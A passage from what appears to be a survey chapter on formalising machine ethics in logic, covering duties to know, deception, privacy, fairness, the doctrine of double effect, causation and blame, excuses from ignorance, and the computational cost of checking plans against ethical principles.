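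The axiom for results that contain "not" also needs correcting, because it omits the requirement that the action has the highest value. As printed, it implies that an agent ought to do everything it can do, including blocking shaft A in the miners' puzzle. Adding the requirement fixes this.

Cignarale's logic is less suited to expressing a duty to find something out. Each action has one precondition, which also determines what the agent learns from it. A car that looks left could see either an empty road or an occupied one, so the designer would have to make these two separate actions, as if the car could choose what to see. The logic can therefore express a duty to take an action that gives someone a particular piece of knowledge, but it cannot easily express a duty to look when the agent doesn't know what it will find, or a duty to know something regardless of how the agent learns it.

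### Lies, secrets and protected attributes

A ban on lying depends only on the speaker's own beliefs. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's notation, F(say-clear/B¬clear) forbids a car to say that the road is clear if it believes otherwise. But an agent can also deceive someone with a true statement. Suppose the car tells its remote operator that its camera shows nobody on the road, but doesn't mention that the road is too dark for the camera to show anyone. To recognise this as deception, the car has to predict that the operator will believe the road is clear. The theory must also allow false beliefs, since nobody can be deceived in a theory that represents only knowledge.

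Privacy is also about what others know. Markovich and colleagues formalise duties as owed by one agent to another, and they distinguish a duty to ensure that others do not know something from a duty to ensure that they cannot know it. A company that stores medical records on an open server may fulfil the first duty if nobody looks, but not the second. They also formalise a right to transparency, under which the company must let a patient know whether a particular person has access, so the patient's knowledge is about what someone else could know.

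A care robot cannot avoid seeing private things. For people who depend on a helper, Markovich and colleagues therefore replace the right to be alone with a power to forbid the helper to pass on what it sees. When a person uses this power, the robot acquires a duty not to pass the information on. They also want to protect her from unwelcome comments, so their formula lets her forbid the helper to make her aware of the private fact. But she usually knows the fact already. She may not want to hear that the robot knows it too, and a formula for that would have to represent what she knows about the robot's knowledge.

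Fairness can require an agent not to know something. Under Belle's definition of fairness through unawareness, if the protected attribute is being male, ¬∃x Knows(Male(x)) must be true at every step of the plan, meaning the agent never knows of anyone that he is male. This also covers some indirect evidence. If the agent knows that an applicant went to a school that admits only boys, it knows that he is male and has broken the rule. If the evidence makes it only 95% likely that the applicant is male, the agent does not know it, so the rule permits the agent to have that evidence.

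The formula also allows an agent to look up a woman's gender and learn that she is not male. The designer can prevent this by requiring that the agent not know whether any given person is male.

An agent that knows nothing about people's gender can still produce an unfair result. In one of Belle's examples, all the men at a company are eligible for a high salary and none of the women are. An agent that promotes everyone without knowing their gender raises only the men's salaries. This result also meets the standard Belle calls equality of opportunity, as the example explains it, because there are no eligible women to treat unfairly.

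Belle also formalises demographic parity, which normally requires that equal proportions of each group get a loan. In the logical version, the agent has to know that all men and all women have one, which means that everyone does. A bank that lent to half the men and half the women would fail this version. Checking ordinary parity requires knowing people's gender, so a designer could require the lending agent not to know it and give a separate auditor the duty to find out.

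### When it pays not to look

A car that must obey only the duties it knows about can keep more actions permissible by not looking. Norms about beliefs may have the same effect, depending on how the designer words them. The table compares three sets of norms for the car with the emergency vehicle behind it. For each set, it gives the lowest subjective total available if the car remains undecided about the cyclist and the lowest available after it looks.

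| Norms | Undecided | Looks, no cyclist | Looks, sees a cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the facts: make way (1), do not move right if a cyclist is there (2) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Make way (1), do not move right if you believe a cyclist is there (2) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Make way only if you can rule out a cyclist (1), do not move right if you cannot (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When norms are about the facts, looking never raises the total number of violations and sometimes lowers it. The reverse is true of the norms in the second row. Under those norms, a car that doesn't know whether a cyclist is there can move right without a violation, but if it looks and sees one, it has to violate one norm or the other. A program that minimised violations would therefore avoid looking, and might hit the cyclist.

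The more cautious norms in the last row prohibit an undecided car from moving right in ignorance, but they give it no reason to look. The car can therefore stay where it is with a total of 0, and the emergency vehicle has to wait.

The designer could add a duty to look whenever the car believes an emergency vehicle is coming but has no settled belief about the cyclist. This norm is local, so a MaxSAT solver can handle it. If the norm has a weight of 1, staying put without looking would no longer give a total of 0. After looking, the car would choose again using its new beliefs.

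But this duty also depends on a belief. A car that never checks its mirrors or listens for sirens will not believe that an emergency vehicle is coming, so it will have no duty to look for a cyclist. Adding a duty to check the mirrors if the car suspects that something is behind it would not solve the problem, because that duty would depend on the suspicion. The designer needs a duty to gather information that does not depend on what the agent already believes, like the hospital's duty to monitor its patients.

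## Causes, intentions and the excuse of ignorance

The five principles that Limarga and colleagues tested all satisfy Consequential Equivalence, so none of them can distinguish two plans that end in the same state. But many moral judgements depend on how an outcome came about. In the trolley problem, a train is about to run over five workmen. In one version, the agent can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the agent can push an onlooker off a bridge into its path, which will kill the onlooker and stop the train. One person dies and five live either way, yet most people accept diverting the train and reject pushing the onlooker.

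The doctrine of double effect, a long-studied principle about actions with both good and bad effects, can explain the difference. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, state it as four conditions that such an action must meet:

- Nature of the act: the action itself is good or indifferent.
- Means-end: the agent does not reach the good effect by means of the bad one.
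- Right intention: the agent intends only the good effect, though it may foresee the bad one.
- Proportionality: the good effect is at least as great as the bad one.

Pushing the onlooker fails the means-end condition because the train would stop only if it hit someone. Diverting the train meets the condition, since the five would live even if the side track were empty.

### Deriving causes from events

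An earlier program by Pereira and Saptawijaya labelled each killing in advance as intentional or unintentional. Berreby and colleagues object that this puts the moral answer into the description of the case. They separate the rules for what happens from the rules for what is permissible, so their program has to infer how an action led to a death.

They use the event calculus, a relative of the situation calculus in which events happen at numbered times on a single timeline. Some events are actions, which an agent has to choose. Others are automatic and happen as soon as their preconditions are true, such as a train running along its track. Berreby and colleagues write the rules in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver searches for the sets of facts that satisfy all the rules. Causation works as follows:

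- An event causes a fluent if the event happens, the fluent is one of its effects, and the fluent is true afterwards.
- A fluent causes an event if it is a precondition of the event, it is true, and the event happens.
- If one thing causes a second and the second causes a third, the first also causes the third.

This avoids a well-known problem with the simplest test for causes, which is to ask whether the outcome would have happened anyway. Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock, while Billy stands ready to throw his own if she does not. The bottle would have shattered without her throw, but the rules still count her throw as a cause because they depend only on the events that took place.

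Preventing something is harder to define, because the program has to reason about an event that never happened. An event E1 prevents an event E2 if E1 makes false something that E2 depends on (directly or through a chain), everything else E2 needs is in place, and E2 does not happen.

In their model of the trolley problem, the five workmen are on section 4 of the main track and the train starts on section 0.

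| | Divert the train | Push the onlooker |
|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | the agent uses the switch | the agent pushes the onlooker onto section 2 |
| Crash | time 4, on the side track | time 2, on section 2 |
| Who dies | the person on the side track | the onlooker |
| What prevents the crash with the five | using the switch | the crash with the onlooker |

An event is undesirable if it ends something that a person has a right to, such as being alive. Under the means-end condition, an action is impermissible if it causes an undesirable event that prevents another undesirable event. Three similar rules cover the other combinations of causing and preventing. Pushing the onlooker causes a fatal crash that prevents the crash with the five, so it is impermissible. Using the switch also causes a fatal crash, but that crash does not prevent anything. The solver finds that using the switch is the only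 permissible choice.

The solver reaches the expected verdict, but its output contains a physical error that a designer who read only the verdict would miss. The train also runs forward at time 0, so at time 1 it is on both tracks. It then vanishes from the main track because only one automatic event can happen at a time and running along the side track takes priority.

A more serious problem is that the proportionality condition compares the number of people in one bad event with the number in one good or prevented event, without adding up the totals. If diverting the train caused two separate crashes that killed three people each, the program would permit the agent to kill six people to save five, because neither crash would involve more people than the one with the five workmen.

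Berreby and colleagues equate intending an event with using it as a means, so the program has no separate rule for the right-intention condition. It therefore gives the same verdict whether an agent diverts the train because it wants to save the workmen or because it wants the person on the side track dead.

### Failing to act

The program has to choose between the switch and the push, so it never evaluates leaving the train alone. Yet people hold agents responsible for what they fail to do, such as not rescuing a drowning child. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, add omissions to the model. An omission happens when an agent could do an action but does not. Its causal effects are the opposite of the action's, so not turning off a light causes it to stay on.

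The extended model also distinguishes automatic events from other people's choices. An agent can cause or prevent an automatic event, but can only enable or exclude another person's choice. If John harms Sam, he causes the harm. If he tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John enables Pat's action and Pat causes the harm. If one agent enables another's action and that action prevents a harm, Berreby and colleagues leave open what to call the first agent's relation to the harm.

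Once the program has found a causal link, it runs alternative versions of the story to test how much depended on the agent's choice:

- Counterfactual validity: would the outcome have been different if the agent had chosen otherwise and everyone else had acted the same where possible?
- Cruciality: was the agent's choice the only way to get the outcome?
- Extrinsic necessity: would the outcome have happened without this choice, whatever anyone did?
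- Elicited necessity: did the choice make the outcome unavoidable?

In the paper's example, Paul finds an injured driver, gives first aid, takes him to safety and calls for help, and the driver fully recovers. If Paul had not called, the driver would have recovered only partially, so the full recovery depends on the call. But the call is not crucial, because muscle rehabilitation could have led to a full recovery later. The first aid is crucial, because the driver would have died without it.

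Berreby and colleagues suggest that extrinsic necessity tends to reduce responsibility and that the other three properties tend to increase it. They do not turn this into a formula, and one of their cases shows why that would be difficult. A gangster who kills on his boss's orders may truthfully say that someone else would have done it if he had refused, but it still seems right to condemn him for murder.

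### Intentions as part of the theory

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) use a version of the event calculus with operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. Their agent may act only if the action is not forbidden, its net goodness exceeds a threshold, the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones, and no bad effect is a means to a good one. They also want to require that the agent would rather not be in the situation, but they leave this to future work because it needs difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different.

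"Machine ethics in the situation calculus" simulates both trolley cases with two people on the main track. Each death counts as −1 and the threshold is 0.5. The agent believes it ought to save the two people, and the program derives from this that the agent intends to save them. Switching passes every test. Pushing fails only the test for means, so even in this theory the agent's intentions do not explain why the verdicts on the two cases differ.

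The intention operator matters in another example. Two self-driving cars each have to hit either a dog or a person, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. The cars have the same options and the same goodness function, but only the car without this intention complies with the doctrine.

The printed formula for net goodness needs correcting. It adds the value of the fluents that an action makes true and subtracts the value of those it makes false. The two people on the track are not dead yet, so saving them makes no fluent false and does not increase the action's net goodness. The simulations run each case with and without the action, and comparing the two runs gives the intended result of one death instead of two.

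To test whether a bad effect is a means, the program deletes every formula that mentions the people or objects involved in that effect and checks whether the good effect still follows. The onlooker's death counts as a means because nothing stops the train once the onlooker is deleted. Deleting the person on the side track still lets the train change tracks and the two people live, so that person's death is not a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition far from perfect. It can fail, for example, when a worker throws the switch at the robot's request and the diverted train then kills that worker. Deleting the worker also removes the rescue, so the test treats the death as a means, although the death did not help anyone. Berreby and colleagues' rules avoid this mistake because the crash that kills the worker prevents nothing.

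Checking an existing machine against the doctrine requires access to its intentions. A planner's explicit goal can serve as its intention, but a system cannot be checked if only its actions are observable. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that intentions cannot be inferred from a goodness function alone. For example, most people would value winning a million dollars but do not intend to win it, because they know they probably can't. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner define intention using the agent's probabilities as well as its values. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action been unable to affect that outcome.

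The situation calculus can represent intentions too. In Khan (2022), *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States*, each agent ranks its goals and intends as many as it can consistently pursue given what it knows, starting with the most important. In one example, where storms never end, a drone's main goal is to reach its destination, and a less important one is to visit another location on the way. If the drone learns of a thunderstorm at that location, it can no longer fly there, so it stops intending the visit but still intends to reach its destination.

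### What caused the outcome

A situation is a history of actions, so it contains the record a causal analysis needs. Batusov and Soutchanski (2018), in *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality*, define the achievement causes of an effect by working backwards through this record. They start with the action that made the effect true for the last time. They then ask what had to be true beforehand for that action to be possible and have this effect, and look for the action that achieved those conditions. They repeat this until no earlier action qualifies.

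Khan and Lespérance (2021), in *Knowing Why*, illustrate the method with a robot that is holding a block, B1. Dropping a fragile block breaks it. Quenching a block, which means cooling it rapidly, makes it fragile. No block is fragile at the start. The robot drops B1, quenches B1, quenches another block called B2, picks up B1 and drops it again. B1 is now broken, and the analysis runs as follows:

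| What had to be true | Action that achieved it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| B1 is broken | drop B1 | 4 |
| B1 is fragile or broken, and the robot is holding it | pick up B1 | 3 |
| B1 is fragile or broken, and the robot's gripper is empty | quench B1 | 1 |
| The robot's gripper is empty | drop B1 | 0 |

The causes are therefore every action except quenching B2, which made no difference to B1.

The first drop counts as a cause only because it emptied the gripper, which allowed the robot to pick the block up. If the robot had kept holding B1, quenched it and then dropped it, the block would still have broken. Khan and Soutchanski note that achievement causes can be unnecessary in this way. A designer who blamed an agent for every achievement cause would therefore blame it for some harmless steps. The designer would also fail to blame a robot that let harm happen by waiting, because a situation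 contains only actions. To cover such cases, the designer would have to add omissions, as Berreby and colleagues do.

Khan and Lespérance make "action a at time t is a cause of φ" a formula that can appear inside Knows. An agent knows the cause of an effect if the same action is a cause in every K-alternative. Suppose the robot does not know at the start whether B1 is fragile. B1 is not fragile in the actual initial situation, S0, but it is in another K-alternative, S1, where the first drop breaks it and no later action matters.

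| Action | Cause in S0? | Cause in S1? | Does the robot know whether it is a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop B1 (time 0) | yes | yes | yes |
| Quench B1 (time 1) | yes | no | no |
| Quench B2 (time 2) | no | no | yes |
| Pick up B1 (time 3) | yes | no | no |
| Drop B1 (time 4) | yes | no | no |

At the end, the robot knows that B1 is broken, because this is true in both K-alternatives. It also knows that the first drop is a cause, but not whether that drop broke the block or only emptied the gripper. These are very different things to be responsible for, so knowing that an action is a cause may not be enough to judge it.

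The robot can find out by sensing whether B1 is made of glass, because it knows that a block was fragile at the start if and only if the block is made of glass. The reading is "no", which eliminates S1, and the robot now knows all four causes. Khan and Lespérance prove that a yes-or-no sensing action reveals the causes whenever all the K-alternatives that fit the reading have the same causes as the actual situation.

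The same uncertainty can extend to whether someone else is to blame. In Khan and Soutchanski's example, a car turns at a junction, a hacker corrupts its collision avoidance system, and the car drives on and turns again. Turning with a corrupted system damages the car. If the system was sound at the start, the hacker's action is a cause of the damage. If it was already corrupt, the first turn caused the damage and the hacker's action did not. In both cases the car knows it is damaged but not whether the hacker is responsible.

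Gathering information can be a cause of harm. Khan and Lespérance describe a thief who goes to a bank, watches a customer enter a PIN, steals the card, drinks a coffee and withdraws $500. Withdrawing the money requires knowing the PIN, so watching the customer is one of the causes of the theft, but drinking the coffee is not.

### How much blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation and blame as separate ingredients of moral responsibility. Their degree of blameworthiness depends on what the agent thought its action would do, compared with the alternatives. Let Pr(φ | a) be the agent's own probability that doing a will lead to the bad outcome φ, and let c(a) be the cost of a. Compared with an alternative a′, the agent's blame for doing a is

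max(0, Pr(φ | a) − Pr(φ | a′)) × (N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))) / N

The number N is larger than any of the costs and determines how much they matter. The agent's overall blame is the highest value this formula gives for any alternative.

Suppose a care robot gives a patient a drug without reading her chart, and she has an allergic reaction. The robot thought there was a 10% chance she was allergic. Reading the chart would have reduced the chance of a reaction to zero, at an extra cost of 1. Giving her nothing would also have avoided a reaction, but at an extra cost of 5 because she would have gone untreated. With N = 10, the blame is 0.1 × 9/10 = 0.09 compared with reading the chart and 0.1 × 5/10 = 0.05 compared with giving her nothing. The robot's degree of blameworthiness is the larger of the two, 0.09. Without the option of reading the chart, it would have been 0.05.

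If the robot had been sure of the allergy, its blame would have been 0.9. If it had been sure there was no allergy, its blame would have been 0, even if it was sure only because it had never looked at a chart. An investigator can correct for this by using the probabilities a careful robot would have had. If the allergy was written on the chart, a careful robot would have been certain of it, so the blame is again 0.9.

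Blame can also exist without causation. Suppose that, just before the block-handling robot drops B1 for the second time, it thinks there is a 50% chance that B1 was fragile from the start and is already broken. It knows that B1 will be broken if it lets go, while the chance that B1 is broken if it holds on is 50%. Ignoring costs, the robot's blame for the second drop is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The blame would be the same if B1 were in fact made of glass and already broken, so that the second drop broke nothing.

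### Grades of guilty mind

American criminal law grades culpability by category instead of by number. It distinguishes doing harm purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently, and for some offences it applies strict liability, which requires no particular state of mind. In *Deontic epistemic stit logic distinguishing modes of mens rea*, Jan Broersen (2011) formalises several of these categories in a stit logic with operators for knowledge and obligation. Each category corresponds to breaking a different kind of duty. A robot that harms a patient because her chart contains an error breaks a duty not to harm her, but not a duty to avoid harming her knowingly.

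We can write similar grades in the situation calculus if the theory includes beliefs and intentions:

| Grade | The agent's state of mind | The robot gives the drug and... |
|---|---|---|
| Purposely | intends the harm | wants to make the patient ill |
| Knowingly | knows that the harm will follow | knows that she is allergic |
| Recklessly | is unsure whether the harm will follow | is unsure whether she is allergic |
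| Negligently | wrongly believes that no harm will follow, but should have checked | assumes that she is not allergic |
| Strict liability | any | has checked everything it could |

This is only an approximation, since the law also asks whether a reckless person ignored a substantial and unjustifiable risk, which would require probabilities.

A theory with only the fluent K cannot distinguish recklessness from negligence or an innocent mistake. The actual situation is always a K-alternative, so if an action causes harm, it does so in at least one of the agent's K-alternatives, and the agent could not have known that the action was safe. Every agent that unknowingly does harm would then count as reckless. The theory needs beliefs that can be false, such as those that Shapiro and colleagues define by ranking K-alternatives.

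### When ignorance excuses

Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo (2025), in *Ignorance as an excuse, formally*, start from an example by the philosopher Rik Peels. A father gives his daughter a piece of chocolate that, unknown to him, a maniac has poisoned. Peels distinguishes four ways in which someone can be ignorant of a truth:

- Disbelieving ignorance: they believe that it is false.
- Deep ignorance: they have never considered it.
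- Suspending ignorance: they have considered it but have not made up their mind.
- Warrantless ignorance: they believe it, but do not know it.

According to Peels, only disbelieving ignorance and deep ignorance can excuse someone fully. If the father has heard on the news that a maniac is poisoning chocolate nearby, and he notices that the bar is open, he is partly to blame for giving it to his daughter, though less than if he had known it was poisoned. Ignorance can also concern what a person's duty is, whether they can fulfil it, or how to do so.

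Kubyshkina and colleagues write Iφ for ignorance that fully excuses. It holds in a world w if φ is true in w but not true in any other world the agent considers. To represent deep ignorance, they let a statement be true, false or neither. The statement "the chocolate might be poisoned" is false in the father's worlds if he has dismissed the idea, and neither true nor false if it has never occurred to him. The situation calculus has no equivalent of the second case, because every fluent is either true or false in every situation.

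Hearing the warning removes the father's excuse. In the situation calculus, an agent learns by eliminating K-alternatives. That would fail here because the warning is not true in any of the worlds the father considers. Eliminating them all would leave only the actual world, which the definition of I ignores, so he would count as ignorant of every truth. Kubyshkina and colleagues instead add a new world in which the warning is true, as is everything he was not ignorant of before. He now considers the possibility of poison, so Iφ is false.

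They also want a plausible warning to remove the excuse even when the warning is false. However, their formal definition requires an announcement to be consistent with everything true in the actual world, which rules out a false one. In discussing the example, they use a weaker test, that the warning must not contradict any truth the father is not ignorant of. The weaker test is better because he cannot compare the warning with facts he is unaware of.

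The operator I describes only the father's state of mind when he acts. A father who turned off the radio to avoid hearing warnings would be in the same state of mind as one who had no radio, so Iφ would be true of both. To tell them apart, we have to know what each could have found out earlier.

The situation calculus can supply this because a situation contains the whole history. Consider two cars that wrongly believe that the side road is clear, swerve into it and hit someone. One car's camera failed on the way. The other's worked, but the car switched it off to save power. At the junction the two cars have the same beliefs and the same options, so any test that considers only that moment must treat them alike. Their histories differ, and the theory can use them to check whether there was an earlier situation in which:

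- the car could have looked at the side road
- the car knew that looking would tell it whether the road was clear
- the car had a reason to look, such as a duty to find out before turning.

If all three are true, the car's ignorance was avoidable and is a poor excuse. The third condition is needed because an agent could almost always have checked something else. The father could have had the chocolate tested in a laboratory, but he had no reason to before he heard the news. The information must also have stayed relevant. If the side road was clear when the car could have looked, but someone stepped into it later, looking might not have helped.

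### Choosing well and judging afterwards

Before acting, an agent needs to know which situations are possible, what each plan would do in them and what it could still find out. If it follows the doctrine of double effect, it also has to work out the causes in each possible future, because a plan may use a death as a means in one K-alternative and not in another. It does not need to calculate whether anyone would blame it. Even if having an excuse is a good standard for judging a machine, it is a poor goal to give one, because a program with that goal would do best by avoiding warnings.

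People who judge the agent afterwards need to know what happened and what caused it, which the agent could not have known for certain when it chose. But they have to set their own knowledge aside when they assess its choice. In the situation calculus, they should evaluate Knows(φ, s) in the situation s where the agent decided, not in a later one. For example, when the robot discovers that its block is not made of glass, everyone learns what broke the block, but this does not change what the robot knew when it let go.

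If several robots witnessed the event, their reports may conflict. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) describes an agent that compares the arguments behind such reports and can treat some claims as more likely than others. But even consistent reports may leave out what the judges need. A log of everything the car did might establish what caused a crash. To tell whether the car was reckless, negligent or unlucky, investigators would also need to know what it believed, what its goals were and when it could have looked but didn't.

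## Computing the answers and what it costs

A robot in a burning building has to finish its reasoning while there is still time to act. As before, suppose it can evacuate the top floor (evac) or put the fire out with carbon dioxide (gas), which injures anyone still there. Both actions are always possible. The fluent Upstairs means that someone is on the top floor, and Injured means that someone is hurt:

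Upstairs(do(a, s)) ≡ Upstairs(s) ∧ a ≠ evac

Injured(do(a, s)) ≡ (a = gas ∧ Upstairs(s)) ∨ Injured(s)

To judge the plan [gas, evac], the robot has to work out whether anyone will be injured at the end. The standard method is regression, which rewrites a question about a later situation as a question about the initial one.

### Working back to the initial situation

The left side of a successor state axiom describes the situation after an action, and the right side describes the situation before it. A program can therefore replace the left side with the right side and remove one action from the question:

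1. The question is Injured(do(evac, do(gas, S0))).
2. By the axiom for Injured, this is equivalent to (evac = gas ∧ Upstairs(do(gas, S0))) ∨ Injured(do(gas, S0)).
3. The unique names axioms make evac = gas false, which leaves Injured(do(gas, S0)).
4. Using the same axiom again gives (gas = gas ∧ Upstairs(S0)) ∨ Injured(S0).
5. Since gas = gas is true, the result is Upstairs(S0) ∨ Injured(S0).

The plan ends with an injury exactly when someone is upstairs or already hurt at the start. For [evac, gas], the same steps give Injured(S0), so the gas hurts nobody if the evacuation comes first. Preconditions regress in the same way. In the care robot's door example, [unlock, open] is executable exactly when Locked(S0) ∧ ¬Open(S0) is true.

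Knowledge needs an extra step. Suppose the robot also has a thermal camera, and the action look gives the reading "warm" if someone is upstairs and "cold" if not. Will the robot know that nobody is hurt if it looks and then releases the gas? The question is Knows(¬Injured, do(gas, do(look, S0))). Releasing the gas gives no informative reading, so the program can regress the statement inside Knows as before:

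Knows(¬Upstairs ∧ ¬Injured, do(look, S0))

Looking keeps only the K-alternatives that would give the same reading as the actual situation. The program therefore splits the question into two conditionals, both of which have to be true:

- Upstairs(S0) → Knows(Upstairs → (¬Upstairs ∧ ¬Injured), S0)
- ¬Upstairs(S0) → Knows(¬Upstairs → (¬Upstairs ∧ ¬Injured), S0)

If someone is upstairs, the first conditional fails, because the actual situation is a K-alternative and contradicts what the robot would have to know. If nobody is upstairs, both conditionals are true, provided the robot knows at the start that nobody is injured. The answer is therefore ¬Upstairs(S0). The robot can check this only by looking, so its plan should branch on the result. Kalala and colleagues extend regression to obligations.

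### What regression leaves unsolved

The formulas above stayed short because half of each cancelled. If an axiom's right side mentions two fluents and neither cancels, each step can double the number of fluents in the formula, so a question about ten actions could become a formula with 1,024 fluents.

The final question may also be hard to answer. If the designer has listed every object and every initial fact about it, the program can check the list. But basic action theories use first-order logic, which allows statements about all objects of some kind, however many there are. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every first-order statement, whether it follows from a given set of axioms. A theorem prover will eventually find a proof if there is one, but otherwise it may search forever, and a robot waiting for the result cannot tell whether a proof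 exists.

Regression also needs a particular plan to work on. The question "is there any plan that gets everyone out?" doesn't specify one, so there is no last action to remove, and another method has to generate the plans.

### A program that searches for plans

Pagnucco and colleagues encode the designer's specification in answer set programming, which researchers applied to planning early on. The program below is an invented example of their design, not their code. Its comments mark the three parts of the encoding, and its robot chooses two actions in a row without looking.

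```
% 1. Initial knowledge: two K-alternatives
world(w0). world(w1).
holds(burning,W,0) :- world(W).
holds(upstairs,w0,0).

% 2. Actions (always possible) and their effects
action(gas). action(evac). step(0..1).
{ occurs(A,T) : action(A) } = 1 :- step(T).
holds(upstairs,W,T+1) :- holds(upstairs,W,T), step(T), not occurs(evac,T).
holds(burning,W,T+1)  :- holds(burning,W,T), step(T), not occurs(gas,T).
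holds(injured,W,T+1)  :- holds(upstairs,W,T), occurs(gas,T).
holds(injured,W,T+1)  :- holds(injured,W,T), step(T).

% 3. Goal and goodness
:- world(W), holds(burning,W,2).
#minimize { 1,W : holds(injured,W,2) }.
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a line that begins with it rules something out. Here, that line rules out any plan that leaves the fire burning in either world, which excludes [evac, evac]. Of the other three plans, [gas, gas] and [gas, evac] injure someone in w0, while [evac, gas] injures nobody, so the solver returns it.

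Two details of the program matter ethically. The fact occurs(A,T) has no argument for the world, so the robot has to do the same thing in both worlds. If the designer wrote occurs(A,W,T), the solver could have the robot release the gas at once in w1 and evacuate first in w0, as if it could see who was upstairs. The last line counts the worlds in which someone is hurt, which amounts to Laplace's rule of treating all K-alternatives as equally likely. A designer who prefers Wald's rule would have to write a different line.

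The solver always finishes, because it replaces the variables with a finite list of worlds, actions and times. This requires the designer to fix the objects and the length of the plan in advance. If the solver finds no plan with two actions, there may still be one with three.

### How quickly the possibilities multiply

With n unknown yes-or-no facts, there can be up to 2ⁿ K-alternatives. If the robot can do any of k actions at each of m steps, there are kᵐ fixed plans. On a care home floor with 12 rooms, if the robot does not know which rooms are occupied or which are locked, there are 24 unknown facts and up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 K-alternatives. With ten actions and eight steps, there are 100 million plans. A program that evaluated a billion combinations of plan and K-alternative per second would need more than 19 days to try them all.

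An answer set program written like the one above would become impractical even earlier. With 24 fluents and nine points in time, the solver would have to process about 3.6 billion possible facts before comparing any plans.

More information greatly shortens the calculation. If a sensor network reports ten of the 24 facts, 16,384 K-alternatives remain, and the same calculation takes 27 minutes. If the robot also plans only five steps ahead, the calculation takes less than two seconds. But there are far more branching plans than fixed ones. If every action gives a yes-or-no reading, a robot choosing among ten actions at each of three steps has 1,000 possible fixed plans and 10 million branching ones.

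The number of possible plans also makes the problem difficult, even when their outcomes are easy to predict. Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, imagines a consequentialist agent that can ask an infallible oracle what any plan would lead to. If the order of actions matters and none may be repeated, the agent has to ask about 15 plans when it has three actions, as in the office fire example of Limarga and colleagues. With four actions there are 64 plans, and with ten there are 9,864,100.

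These figures are for a program that tries every possibility. Real solvers do better because they can identify why one plan fails and discard every other plan that would fail for the same reason. Complexity theory studies whether such shortcuts always exist.

### Checking a plan against a principle

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work grows with the size of the input in the worst case. Three classes are relevant here:

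- P: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. In linear time, which is faster than most of this class, a plan twice as long takes about twice as long to check.
- co-NP: whenever the answer is "no", there is a counterexample that a program can check quickly. Finding the counterexample may mean trying exponentially many candidates.
- PSPACE: a program needs only a moderate amount of memory, but it may need exponential time.

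A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for problems complete for co-NP or PSPACE.

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) work out how hard it is to check a finished plan against six ethical principles. They assume the agent knows the initial state completely.

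| Principle | What the program has to establish | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | No action in the plan is bad in itself | linear time |
| Do-no-harm | No harm at the end would have been absent if the agent had skipped some of its actions | co-NP-complete |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | No harm at the end is a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | No harm is a means, and four quickly checked conditions are met | co-NP-complete |
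| Asimovian | No other plan would have prevented any harm present at the end | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable state has higher utility | PSPACE-complete |

Do-no-harm is difficult to compute because harm can have more than one sufficient cause. Suppose the robot opens two gas valves, either of which would suffocate a worker. The worker would be saved only if the robot left both closed. The program therefore has to consider combinations of skipped actions, and a plan with m actions has 2ᵐ such combinations. The printed proof that the problem is this hard contains a small error, since none of its actions can remove the harm. The proof works if action G can remove it.

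Utilitarianism is harder because the program has to compare the plan with everything else the agent could have done. Lindner and colleagues show this by taking any planning problem and adding two actions. One is always available and produces one unit of utility. The other produces another unit, but only after the original goal is reached. The plan consisting of only the first action is permissible exactly when the original problem has no solution, so checking a one-action plan can be as hard as solving an arbitrary planning problem.

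The Asimovian principle is almost the same test as the Harm Avoidance principle of Limarga and colleagues, who judge a plan against a given set of alternatives. The check is easy with 15 alternatives, but the care home robot has 100 million plans, and going through them all is difficult.

Stenseke summarises a longer version of Lindner and colleagues' work from 2020, which adds a deontological principle about goals that also takes linear time. By contrast, an earlier analysis, *On the computational complexity of action evaluations*, placed deontology and consequentialism in equivalent complexity classes and found hedonism easier than both. Lindner and colleagues' deontology is fast because the designer has already labelled every action good, bad or neutral. Stenseke points out that a rule such as "do not harm others" is quick to apply only if the agent can already recognise which actions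 would cause harm.

Incomplete knowledge makes even simple duties harder to check. Suppose a duty forbids releasing gas when some complicated condition on the 24 unknown facts is true. To confirm that a plan never breaks the duty, the program has to show that the condition is false in every K-alternative, which is co-NP-complete in general. With unreliable sensors, finding the best strategy is PSPACE-complete for a fixed number of steps, according to Stenseke, and undecidable over an infinite horizon.

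### What happens in practice

A worst-case hardness result shows that any fast method will fail on some inputs, if the usual assumptions about complexity classes hold. It does not show that a robot will encounter those inputs, or that small inputs are hard. Stenseke notes that even a polynomial-time method can be too slow to use if the exponent is large. Many problems that are hard in general also become manageable when one part of the input stays small. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The results support this if "perfect" means finding the best action quickly in every possible case, but they do not show how often a machine would fail on an ordinary hospital ward or road.

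Run times reported in *Moral Planning* (Benninger 2018) give some idea of the cost. Benninger modified Fast Downward, a standard planner, to obey the do-no-harm principle and tested it on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. This version adds cats, which die if the player or a crate moves onto them, and trains, which crash into crates left on the track.

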